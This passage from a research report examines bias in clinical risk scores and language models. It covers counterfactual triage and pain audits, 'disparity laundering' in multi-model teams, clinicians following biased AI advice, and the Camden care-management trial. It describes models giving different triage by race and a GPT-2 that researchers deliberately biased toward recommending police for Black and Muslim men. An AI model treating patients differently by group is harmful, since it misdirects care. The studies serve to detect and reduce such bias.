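where the covariance is taken among patients with the same other inputs. E[D²] can't be negative, so the change has to earn its place by moving predictions in the same direction as the true outcome. If it moves them in the opposite direction, as in the example, both parts increase the error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out an input when it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, once the remaining inputs have been allowed for. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, they find that more information does generally help, as Manski's side would expect.

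The researchers tested the idea on the synthetic version of the data from the cost score study. They compared two models that predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and the patient's age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients for enrolment, and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. But the researchers removed past spending and demographics together, so the test can't show how much harm came from including race. Most of the harm may well have come from including past spending.

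A developer can calculate how an input relates to the label, but seldom knows how it relates to the true outcome, because nobody has recorded that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it in a smaller group of patients, even if there are too few of them to train a tool.

### Correcting a fault or building one in

Zink and colleagues agree that race adjustments can backfire when the label is biased, so the two papers are compatible. The disagreement over any particular tool is about whether its race term corrects a fault in the data or introduces one. To find out, researchers need to compare the tool with and without race, in each group, against a measure of patients' health that doesn't depend on the care they received.

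| Tool | Race corrects a fault if | Race builds one in if | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney formula | Black patients' kidneys filter better than other patients' at the same creatinine level | The early studies were unrepresentative | Filtration measured directly in a large and varied group |
| Lung test | Healthy Black people have smaller lungs and are no worse off for it | Pollution, poverty or illness made their lungs smaller | Breathlessness and death rates among people with the same lung capacity |
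| Birth calculator | Black women's labours more often fail for medical reasons | Doctors decide to operate on Black women sooner | Results from hospitals with strict rules on when to operate |
| Colorectal cancer score | Black people with the same recorded inputs get more cancer | Doctors look harder for cancer in Black patients | Cancer rates in groups with equal screening |

The colorectal score does fairly well on this test. Its label came partly from state cancer registries and death records, and if Black participants were screened less, the data would more likely undercount their cancers than overcount them. The birth calculator looks much weaker because the outcome it predicts includes a doctor's decision to operate.

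A race adjustment that reduces a group's access to care needs better evidence than one that increases it, because its errors do more harm. Even if direct measurements showed that the old kidney multiplier was right on average, it would still have been wrong for many Black patients, and those whose results it inflated lost time on the transplant list. An equally rough adjustment in a cancer score mostly leads to some unnecessary screening.

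Deleting the term doesn't guarantee that a tool doesn't use race either, since some models can detect it from an X-ray. Where possible, it is better to replace race with whatever it stands in for. Doctors can check a doubtful kidney result by measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. The cancer score is harder to fix. Clinics could ask every patient more carefully about their relatives, but by the calculation above this would account for only a small part of the 38%, and researchers have not yet identified what explains the rest precisely enough to put it into a formula.

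## Do language models take the same symptoms equally seriously?

A hospital can remove race from a kidney formula by deleting one term, but a language model has no such term to delete. A patient's race or sex may be stated in the case description or implied by a name or a way of writing, and nobody can tell from inspecting the software how much those words affect the model's answer. Researchers can test their effect by changing the words and checking whether the answer changes.

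### One patient, described twice

A counterfactual audit gives a model the same case several times and changes only the patient's demographic description. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) includes one such case in full, based on the records of a real emergency department. A 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a medical procedure, and no other symptoms. The researchers made two copies of the description that differed only in whether they said "White male" or "Black male".

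They gave each copy to a team of five instances of Qwen3, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download and run. Each instance chose a level on the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent. All five put the white patient at level 3, while three put the Black patient at level 2. The instances then saw one another's answers and could revise their own. The two that had chosen level 3 for the Black patient switched to 2, so the team's final decision was one level more urgent for him than for the white patient.

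This doesn't yet show bias, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer an identical question differently each time. The same kind of team assessed another patient in three separate runs:

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White version | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Black version | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who saw only the second run would conclude that race made no difference. Researchers therefore repeat each question and measure the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. Differences between the Black and white versions are evidence of bias only if they occur more often than that or mostly go in one direction. The pattern also has to hold across many cases.

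### Pain ratings and opioids

The most recent audit of pain treatment found almost no difference between patients. In November 2026, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some ran in more than one configuration, for example with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for a total of 24 configurations.

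The researchers used six short cases of their own, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone, and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. They paired each case with eight patients, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. One version of the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, and another implied them only through a name, such as Jamal or Emily. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man who had the same complaint.

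There were 1,386 such comparisons across 58,080 answers. With that many, some will look significant by chance, but none did after correcting for this across the whole study. Correcting within each model left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. The largest difference in pain ratings on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points out of 10. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on had the largest difference in opioid offers, with a rate 10 percentage points higher for Black men than for white men.

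When the prompt stated race and sex, Gemma 3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in 17.9% of pairs of identical prompts and 19.3% of pairs in which the patient's identity differed. An auditor who hadn't repeated identical prompts might have attributed the full 19.3% to the patient's identity.

Gemma 3 rated the pain of a white man called Greg Baker lower than that of patients with any of the 15 other names. On average, patients in the other seven groups got ratings 0.13 points higher than his, but their ratings differed by only 0.01 points from those of a second white man, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, it would have seemed to show a bias against white men. The differences are tiny and the researchers didn't test them formally, but they are a good reason to use several names per group.

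In an early trial of the method, each case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four models returned the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers, with almost no difference between groups. Unlike the nurses in the earlier experiment, the models did not discount women's ratings. But copying a number takes no judgement, so Young and Matthews replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour such as pacing and grimacing. Their main results therefore concern how models interpret signs of pain, while the early trial bears more directly on whether models accept patients' own ratings.

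The evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the data rule out a gap in opioid offers of more than about 16 percentage points in any model. A gap like the 17 points once found among emergency staff treating broken limbs would therefore probably have been detected, but a gap of 5 points could have been missed. About half of the configurations also offered an opioid in nearly every case, so bias could have had little effect on their decisions.

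The three closed models, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small versions, and their makers had already released newer ones. But the panel also included Beam, an open model released in October 2026, which was one of the models that rated a Black patient's pain slightly higher.

Older models did worse. Young and Matthews cite a study in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently depending on the patient's race and gender. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Newer models may have improved, but the studies also used different tasks.

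Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white man, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the configuration. For cases like these, a hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race does.

### Emergency triage

Audits of triage have found more differences. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest earlier audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often advised CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

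The models also more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. An unnecessary mental health assessment could repeat the experience of the patients with autoimmune diseases whose doctors looked for a psychological cause of a physical illness. All nine models date from before April 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

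*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 352 real cases from children's emergency care. The models assigned each case a triage level, first with no background information and then with one detail added at a time, such as race, insurance or housing, which the prompt told them to ignore. The study also ran the unaltered cases five times and excluded one model that gave the same answer every time for only 3.7% of them. In the other nine models, the added details changed between 5% and 41% of answers. Neither larger models nor those trained on medical text were reliably more consistent.

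Most of these changes were not racial bias. The table shows how often a detail led Qwen2.5-7B to rate a case as less or more urgent. This model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

| Detail added | Less urgent | More urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
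| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding "White" changed almost as many answers as adding "Black", and each word moved about as many cases in one direction as in the other. The model seems to have responded to almost any extra phrase. Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal this sensitivity, so an audit also needs a control phrase unrelated to health or status, such as the colour of the patient's coat.

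The other details had a more consistent effect, with cases rated more urgent when there were signs of hardship and less urgent when there were signs of security. The triage level is supposed to reflect a child's condition on arrival, even though a homeless child may well be at greater risk after leaving hospital. Giving a child a less urgent rating for having a stable home is the more worrying error, because it can delay urgent treatment.

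Aljohani and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B further on about 117,000 generated case descriptions paired with the levels that nurses had assigned. This reduced the share of changed answers from 16.0% to 5.3%. The retrained model moved every case to a more urgent level when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore added text. But nurses' own triage errors can differ by race, and a model that had learned those errors could still pass a counterfactual audit, which checks only whether its answers are consistent.

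### A small but consistent gap in teams of models

Wang and colleagues did find a consistent racial pattern. They tested 120 emergency cases with five open models and four ways for a team of model instances to share answers. They ran each of the 20 combinations of model and sharing method three times, for 60 runs. In 57 runs, the models rated the cases as more urgent on average when the patient was Black than when the patient was white. In the other three, the averages were equal.

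Most decisions were the same for the Black and white versions of a patient, so the figure of 57 out of 60 does not mean that being Black almost always changed the answer. With one way of sharing answers, for example, Qwen3's final decisions differed in 29 of 360 pairs. It rated the Black version more urgent in 23 of these and the white version more urgent in 6, an average gap of (23 − 6)/360, or 0.047 of a triage level. Across all 20 combinations, the average gap ranged from about 0.02 to 0.07. On the 60 cases where the researchers checked accuracy, the models differed from the recorded triage level by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, so their ordinary errors were more than ten times the racial gap.

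Random variation can't easily explain the pattern, because it should produce about as many changes in each direction. In the teams built from Llama 3.3, all 70 differences made the Black version more urgent. The 60 runs reused the same 120 cases, though, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate studies would be. The Hispanic and Asian versions also came out more urgent than the white ones in nearly every combination. The word "White" may therefore have lowered the urgency, rather than "Black" raising it.

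Developers often combine several model instances in the hope that discussion will correct individual mistakes. After discussion, the gap grew in 12 of the 20 combinations and shrank in 7. In the case of the man with a fever, discussion eliminated the only two answers that had treated both patients alike. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because the final decision looks like a neutral consensus. When the researchers asked two of the models for reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race.

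Telling the team to be fair at the final step had almost no effect. Removing race from the text at that step didn't help either, because the earlier answers already reflected race. Asking every instance to watch for its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

The researchers favour a method that gives each of the five instances a different version of the patient and lets them discuss the case. With most ways of sharing answers, the instances that read the Black and white versions then gave more similar answers. The final step makes a single decision for everyone, so there can be no racial gap. Removing race from every instance's text is simpler, also guarantees equal answers, and had little effect on accuracy. Neither remedy is proven when something else, such as a name, indicates race, and removing race could also hide a fact that matters for a particular disease.

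All five models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. But hospitals increasingly run open models on their own computers for privacy, and may keep using an older model long after a better one appears.

### How patients write

A patient's writing style remains in a message even after the word "Black" is removed. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of writing style using 147 health questions posted on Reddit and 61 cancer cases that each included a patient's message. They altered the style of each text while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They then asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a doctor or have a test.

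The table gives results for the advice on managing at home. The last column shows how much more often the models recommended less care, compared with their responses to the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice that changed | Increase in reduced care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 1.0 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.6 points |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8% | 3.0 points |
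| Dramatic wording | 12.9% | 6.5 points |

The increase for typing errors was not statistically significant, so they changed the advice but did not clearly reduce care. Dramatic wording had the largest effect, which recalls the "drama queen" stereotype that Kidd and Carel described. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

Spaces and typing errors contain no information about a patient's illness, so they shouldn't change a model's advice. Hesitant wording may justify a change, because a patient who isn't sure about a symptom has given weaker evidence of it. The small language model that Gourabathina and colleagues used to rewrite messages in hesitant and dramatic language may also have altered some of the facts.

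The study is weaker evidence about people with limited English, because the researchers represented them with typing errors and extra spaces. Someone writing in a second language is more likely to choose an unusual word for a symptom or leave out a detail. The four models tested (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med) are now out of date. Joshi et al. (2026) have since published a dataset for testing how flawed input affects language models, which researchers could use to check whether newer models are less affected.

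Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which stigmatising language about patients made models recommend less aggressive treatment, and more such language had a stronger effect. This supports the earlier concern that a doctor's doubts could pass through the notes to a model, but the audit didn't separately measure the effect of milder phrases such as "claims" or "poor historian".

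### AI note-taking

Language models also write some of the notes. Gourabathina and colleagues mention that Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, has used GPT-4 to help create them. Some tools transcribe the consultation and draft a note for the doctor to check.

Such a tool could lose a symptom if its speech recognition mistranscribes a patient whose accent was rare in its training data, or if its summary understates what the patient said. If a woman says that her pain comes and goes but was so bad last night that she couldn't stand, a note that mentions only "intermittent pain" omits the most important part. A model trained on doctors' notes might also copy their habit of writing that patients "claim" or "deny" symptoms.

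The audits of pain and triage would miss this because they begin with a finished case description. A suitable test would have people with different accents, and people speaking through interpreters, describe the same symptoms from a script. Researchers could then count how many symptoms reached the note and how many missing ones the doctor added when checking it. Without results from such tests, it is unclear whether note-taking tools record symptoms equally well for everyone. The tools could even help some patients, because a complete recording preserves details a busy doctor might not write down.

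### From a short case to a real clinic

Most audits give a model a short case in a fresh conversation, but a model in a clinic may work with a long record and its own earlier answers. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked four models to divide priority for treatment between two patients, one of whom had a slightly better chance of benefiting. They then added a sentence that contrasted the patients, for example by sex or income, and asked again. The model could see its first answer in one set-up and started afresh in the other.

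Although the facts were the same in both set-ups, the effect of the added sentence differed significantly between them in 16 of 32 comparisons, often going in opposite directions. GPT-5-mini moved further towards the patient with the lower chance of benefiting when its first answer was visible, while DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly did the reverse. Repeating the question may have suggested that the new information should matter. An audit that uses fresh conversations could therefore get even the direction of a bias wrong for a model used in continuing ones. The study also included GPT-5.2, which was a leading model when the tests ran in spring 2026 but no longer is.

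Young and Matthews limited answers to a few fixed fields and one sentence of explanation, which could also hide bias. They caution that longer notes, dialect or free text might produce different results. The results also don't show whether a doctor would follow the model's advice.

### Prejudice, disease rates or overcorrection

In the recent audits, the models tended to rate Black patients as being in a little more pain or needing care a little more urgently, the opposite of what they would have done if they had simply copied doctors and nurses.

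One possible reason is that some diseases are more common in some groups. Sickle cell disease, for example, is much more common among Black Americans, so a model that suggested it sooner for a Black patient with severe unexplained pain would be using real information. This explanation seems less likely to apply to a fever after a procedure.

Another possible explanation is overcorrection. Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, and Young and Matthews suggest that this may push the answers slightly in favour of minority patients. If so, the effect should be weaker when only a name hints at race, and it was slightly weaker. Black patients' pain ratings were higher than white patients' in 15 of 17 configurations when the prompt stated race, and in 12 of 17 when it used names.

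A model's recommendations can reflect prejudice even when they lead to more care. The model might associate Black or homeless patients with severe illness or psychiatric trouble, and recommend urgent treatment because of that stereotype. Wang and colleagues argue that extra urgency for one group is harmful in any case, because it takes staff away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary tests. The extra urgency would offset nurses' undertriage of Black patients only if the model raised the urgency of the particular patients whom nurses had underrated, and nothing in the audit suggests that it did.

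Two tests together would do much to distinguish between these explanations. The first would run the same audit on a model before and after the training stage that teaches it how to respond to people. A shift that appeared only after that stage would point to overcorrection.

The second test would use real cases with known outcomes and give the model four versions of each, one with the patient's race, one with only a name, one with an irrelevant phrase and one with nothing added. If mentioning race made the model's estimates more accurate for each group, race would be providing real information about disease. If it made them less accurate, and the first test had ruled out overcorrection, a stereotype would be the most likely explanation. The outcome would have to depend little on the care each group received, such as the result of a blood test that every patient had.

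Jarrett and colleagues, whom Young and Matthews cite, did something close to the second test by checking changes in triage against patients' outcomes. They found harmful changes when the case mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

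## Do clinicians correct a biased score, and does a better score change care?

Audits measure what a model advises, but in most clinics a doctor or nurse makes the decision. If clinicians overrule bad advice, a biased tool does less harm than its audit suggests. In the cost score study, doctors corrected little of the bias, but the data couldn't show why. Experiments give clearer evidence because the researchers control the advice and the description of the patient.

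### Biased advice about emergency calls

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

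Some participants got no advice. Others got advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that the researchers had deliberately biased. Training it on 2,000 short sentences was enough to make it suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence. Other groups got the same two kinds of advice from an unbiased model.

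The table shows clinicians' odds of calling the police, where 1 means that the man's race or religion made no difference.

| Comparison | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men and men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

Without advice, the clinicians showed no clear bias. When given biased recommendations, both the clinicians and the participants without medical expertise called the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Neither group showed a significant difference when given biased flags.

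Adam and colleagues conclude that careful wording can reduce the harm from a biased model. Wording clearly affected whether clinicians followed the advice. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds that clinicians called them nearly tripled, while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect. The evidence that flags reduced the racial gap is weaker, because the margin of error around the 1.12 runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54.

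Good advice also influenced clinicians less when it came as a flag. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, compared with 1.57 for a flag. A hospital that replaces recommendations with flags may therefore protect patients from a biased model but lose some of the benefit of an unbiased one.

The summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have made participants guard against bias. The finding that participants were unbiased without advice may therefore not hold in a real emergency.

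### Experience, explanations and warnings

Experienced doctors resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

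University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations of AI predictions did not help clinicians recover from the serious drop in accuracy that biased models caused. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help hospital clinicians spot bad predictions when diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Some of the models were biased, and their explanations showed that they relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

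Telling people beforehand that the software makes mistakes may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in experiments that participants classifying tissue samples repeated a biased system's errors less often if they had been warned. But the diseases and samples were invented so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge, and it is unclear whether a warning would still work on a doctor who has seen it every day for a year.

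### A fair model that widened a gap

Advice from a tool that treats groups equally can also widen a disparity. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, asked doctors from 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. The main analysis included diagnoses of up to ten images per doctor from 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors. For each image, doctors typed up to three diagnoses, then saw the software's suggestion, which they could ignore, add to their list or make their leading diagnosis.

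Without help, dermatologists included the right disease among their possible diagnoses 38% of the time, and primary care doctors 19%. Doctors overall were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The standard version of the software was right for 47% of images, and its accuracy was very similar across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, the software raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care doctors.

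Among primary care doctors, however, the gap between light and dark skin widened by five points. About a third of the images showed dark skin, so an average gain of nine points implies a gain of roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin. Patients with dark skin would still have been better off with the software, so it would be hard to justify withdrawing it because of the wider gap alone. But a hospital that reported only the average gain would hide the difference.

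Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know too little about how diseases look on dark skin to judge which suggestions they can rule out. This fits the results for dermatologists, whose gap did not widen significantly. It also fits the finding that primary care doctors who saw mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin before they had help. If this explanation is right, a hospital would need to train its doctors as well as test its software.

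The doctors in this experiment replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment did much worse, perhaps because a run of correct suggestions had won their trust. The doctors in the skin experiment had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and they learned the right answer after every image, so they could see how often the software was wrong.

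The layout of the screen mattered about as much as the advice. The button for adopting the suggestion as the leading diagnosis appeared at the top of the list for some doctors and at the bottom for others. With the button at the bottom, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis was 12 percentage points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary care doctors. An audit of the software alone would miss this effect.

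### Chest pain in a white man and a Black woman

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors use a language model's advice equally well for different patients. Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor who described feeling tired and short of breath after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, reading the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's care, and after each one they could consult GPT-4 and change their answer.

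| Average share of correct answers | White man | Black woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before GPT-4 | 47% | 63% |
| After GPT-4 | 65% | 80% |

Both groups of doctors improved by about 18 percentage points, so the advice neither widened nor narrowed the gap between them. Only 12% of the doctors initially chose the correct answer, which was to give the patient a full dose of aspirin and refer them to the emergency department. Another 26% would have sent the patient home for a week with a daily baby aspirin.

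The study offers only limited reassurance. GPT-4's advice did not differ by race or sex, so the experiment can't show what doctors would do with biased advice. With one case and only 25 doctors in each group, the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in how much the groups improved. No doctors reconsidered their answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' decisions, but in this one the doctors did better for the Black woman from the start. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

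The advice also changed between versions. By May 2024, an updated ChatGPT sometimes recommended that the same patient have a stress test within two or three days instead of going to the emergency department. A hospital's test of a tool may therefore not apply after the tool is updated.

Other trials have mostly tested whether language models improve doctors' decisions in general, and none appears to have compared patients by race on a larger scale. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. In another trial, of 50 doctors making diagnoses, those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of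 Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Both trials used models that are now well out of date, but doctors may also struggle to use newer ones. Doctors who misjudge when to overrule software can let bias through and lose the benefit of good advice, so clinical judgement is a poor substitute for fixing a biased tool.

### The Camden trial

Some people think that fixing a hospital's tool changes little, even if doctors use the new score as intended, because patients still need an effective service that they can reach. The best evidence for this view comes from Camden, New Jersey, where 37% of residents lived below the poverty line in 2017.

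The Camden Coalition, a local health care organisation, used daily hospital data to find people with repeated admissions, several chronic illnesses and problems such as homelessness or addiction. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them after they left hospital, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. An article by Atul Gawande in the New Yorker made the programme famous, and other cities copied it.

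Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. About 55% were Black and 30% Hispanic. Within 180 days, 62.3% of programme patients and 61.7% of the others were readmitted to hospital. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about six percentage points.

Hospital admissions fell by similar amounts in the programme and control groups. The share of the programme's patients who were admitted was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined than in the six months before, so without a control group the programme would have looked very successful. Staff had selected people at an unusually bad time, and such periods often end without any help, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Comparing the six months after enrolment with the period 12 to 18 months before it would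 have shown a rise of 29 points.

This is a serious problem for the claim that fairer scores lead to fairer health. The Camden team found very sick people in a poor city, most of them Black or Hispanic, and gave them intensive help, as critics of the cost score wanted. If a programme doesn't keep such people out of hospital, distributing its places more fairly won't either. But programmes differ in their effects, and extra nursing may have worked better for the patients in the cost score study, who belonged to a much broader group with stable insurance.

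### Did the programme fail, or did its staff fail to deliver it?

Only 28% of patients received both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within a week. Some patients had no phone or stable home, and doctors had few free appointments. The approach might have worked if it had been delivered better.

Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024), in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, checked this for the 561 participants who were on Medicaid. In the control group, 27% saw a clinician at an office within 14 days of leaving hospital. The programme raised that share by 15 percentage points but had no significant effect on readmissions or emergency visits. The researchers conclude that coordinating care may not be enough for people with such complicated lives. Jeffrey Brenner, who founded the Camden Coalition, had told the New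 York Times, "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially," and said that patients also needed things like housing.

The evidence against the delivery explanation is incomplete, however, because most patients in the programme still had no appointment within 14 days. Even if an early appointment lowered a patient's risk of readmission by 20 points, giving one to an extra 15% of patients would lower the overall rate by only 3 points. The estimated change for Medicaid patients was a 3.3-point fall, with a margin of error from an 11-point fall to a 4-point rise. Early appointments may therefore help the people who get them.

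In *Outcomes of a Citywide Campaign to Reduce Medicaid Hospital Readmissions*, Wiest, Yang and colleagues (2019) found fewer readmissions among Camden patients who saw a primary care doctor within a week. But the study was not randomised, and people who get to an appointment that quickly may be healthier or have more support at home.

Trials of similar programmes have had mixed results:

- Carter, Hassan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Community Health Workers on 30-Day Hospital Readmissions*, found that support from community health workers reduced readmissions among 550 adults. In a later breakdown, the effect was clear for patients who went to short-term rehabilitation but not for those who went straight home.
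- In *Effectiveness of Telephone-Based Health Coaching for Patients with Chronic Conditions*, coaching did not delay readmission in any of three groups of patients, although those with heart failure had fewer admissions.
- Finkelstein's team cites earlier trials, mostly among older patients with simpler needs, in which help after leaving hospital cut readmissions by 15% to 45%.

So the Camden result shows that a hospital can't assume a place on its care management programme improves a patient's health, though it doesn't show that care management never works. Doubt about benefit applies much less to an eye examination for someone with diabetes, because effective treatment exists if the software finds disease.

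### What an average can hide

An average effect near zero could mean that the programme helped nobody, or that it helped a few people but not enough to change the average much. If risk fell by 13 points for a fifth of patients and did not change for the rest, the average fall would be 2.6 points. The Camden trial could reliably detect only a fall of 9.6 points or more.

In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) looked for such a group. They used information collected before the random assignment to predict which patients would take part, applied the same prediction to the control group, and compared patients in the two groups who were equally likely to engage. Comparing patients who took part fully with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who keep appointments may do better anyway.

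| Readmitted to hospital | Usual care | Programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients, within 30 days | 30.1% | 26.7% |
| Likeliest fifth to engage, within 30 days | 31.2% | 19.0% |
| All patients, within 180 days | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Likeliest fifth to engage, within 180 days | 66.2% | 53.2% |

The method is sensible, but the result is tentative. The fifth of patients most likely to engage contained only 156 people. The 30-day difference was barely statistically significant after adjustment, and the 180-day difference in the share readmitted was not significant. The researchers chose their definition of engagement after the trial and tested several outcomes, which made a positive result by chance more likely. Three of the five researchers also worked for the Camden Coalition. A new trial restricted to patients likely to engage would be much more convincing.

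### Need and benefit

If the finding is right, the patients who gained most had been admitted to hospital less often than average. The fifth of patients most likely to benefit had an average of 2.0 admissions in the previous six months, compared with 2.7 for everyone in the trial. *Implementation Science Workshop*, an account of a New York clinic for heavy users of care, similarly warns that intensive help may do little for some patients, while others may benefit from something cheaper.

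Benefit is the difference that a service makes to a patient's risk:

benefit = risk without the service − risk with the service

Here are three hypothetical groups of patients with different risks of returning to hospital:

| Patients | Risk without the programme | Risk with it | Readmissions prevented per 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many admissions, homeless | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Several illnesses, stable home | 50% | 35% | 15 |
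| One well-controlled illness | 10% | 9% | 1 |

A perfectly accurate and unbiased risk score would put the homeless patients first, and a programme with 100 places would then prevent 2 readmissions. Giving the places to the second group would prevent 15. Training a tool to find that group is much harder than replacing cost with illness as the label, because no record shows how much the programme would help a patient. Each person either joins or doesn't, so nobody can observe their risk both with and without the programme. Researchers can estimate the difference by randomly assigning similar people to the programme or to usual care, but doing this for many kinds of patient takes large trials, and the Camden trial was too small.

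Choosing patients by predicted benefit could also create a new disparity. In Camden, Black patients made up 55% of all participants but 45% of those most likely to engage, while Hispanic patients made up 30% and 53%. Homeless patients made up 10% of all participants and 4% of those most likely to engage. They have as much need as anyone, but a programme built on home visits and phone calls suits them badly. A tool trained on the programme's results would correctly predict that they would benefit little, and the nurses would go to other patients.

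That prediction would apply only to the programme as it was. Yang and colleagues point out that managers can respond to low engagement by choosing different patients or changing what they offer. The Camden Coalition has since added housing and legal help, which might lower the 78% in the example.

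## Can audits find the bias, and who has to carry them out?

It took outside researchers to find the bias in the cost score, because the usual accuracy check found almost nothing. Members of the same team later worked with dozens of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and regulators. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) set out the method they had used so that organisations could check their own tools.

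### The audit, step by step

An audit starts with a list of every algorithm the hospital uses. Staff may not think of a score as an algorithm, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest asking open questions about how staff make decisions, and searching the hospital's databases for words such as "risk" and "index".

For each tool, the auditor then writes down what it should measure and what its label records. The label can be hard to identify. In the playbook's example, a team leader calls a tool a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, but can't say which variable it predicts. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's costs. The table gives four other mismatches from the playbook.

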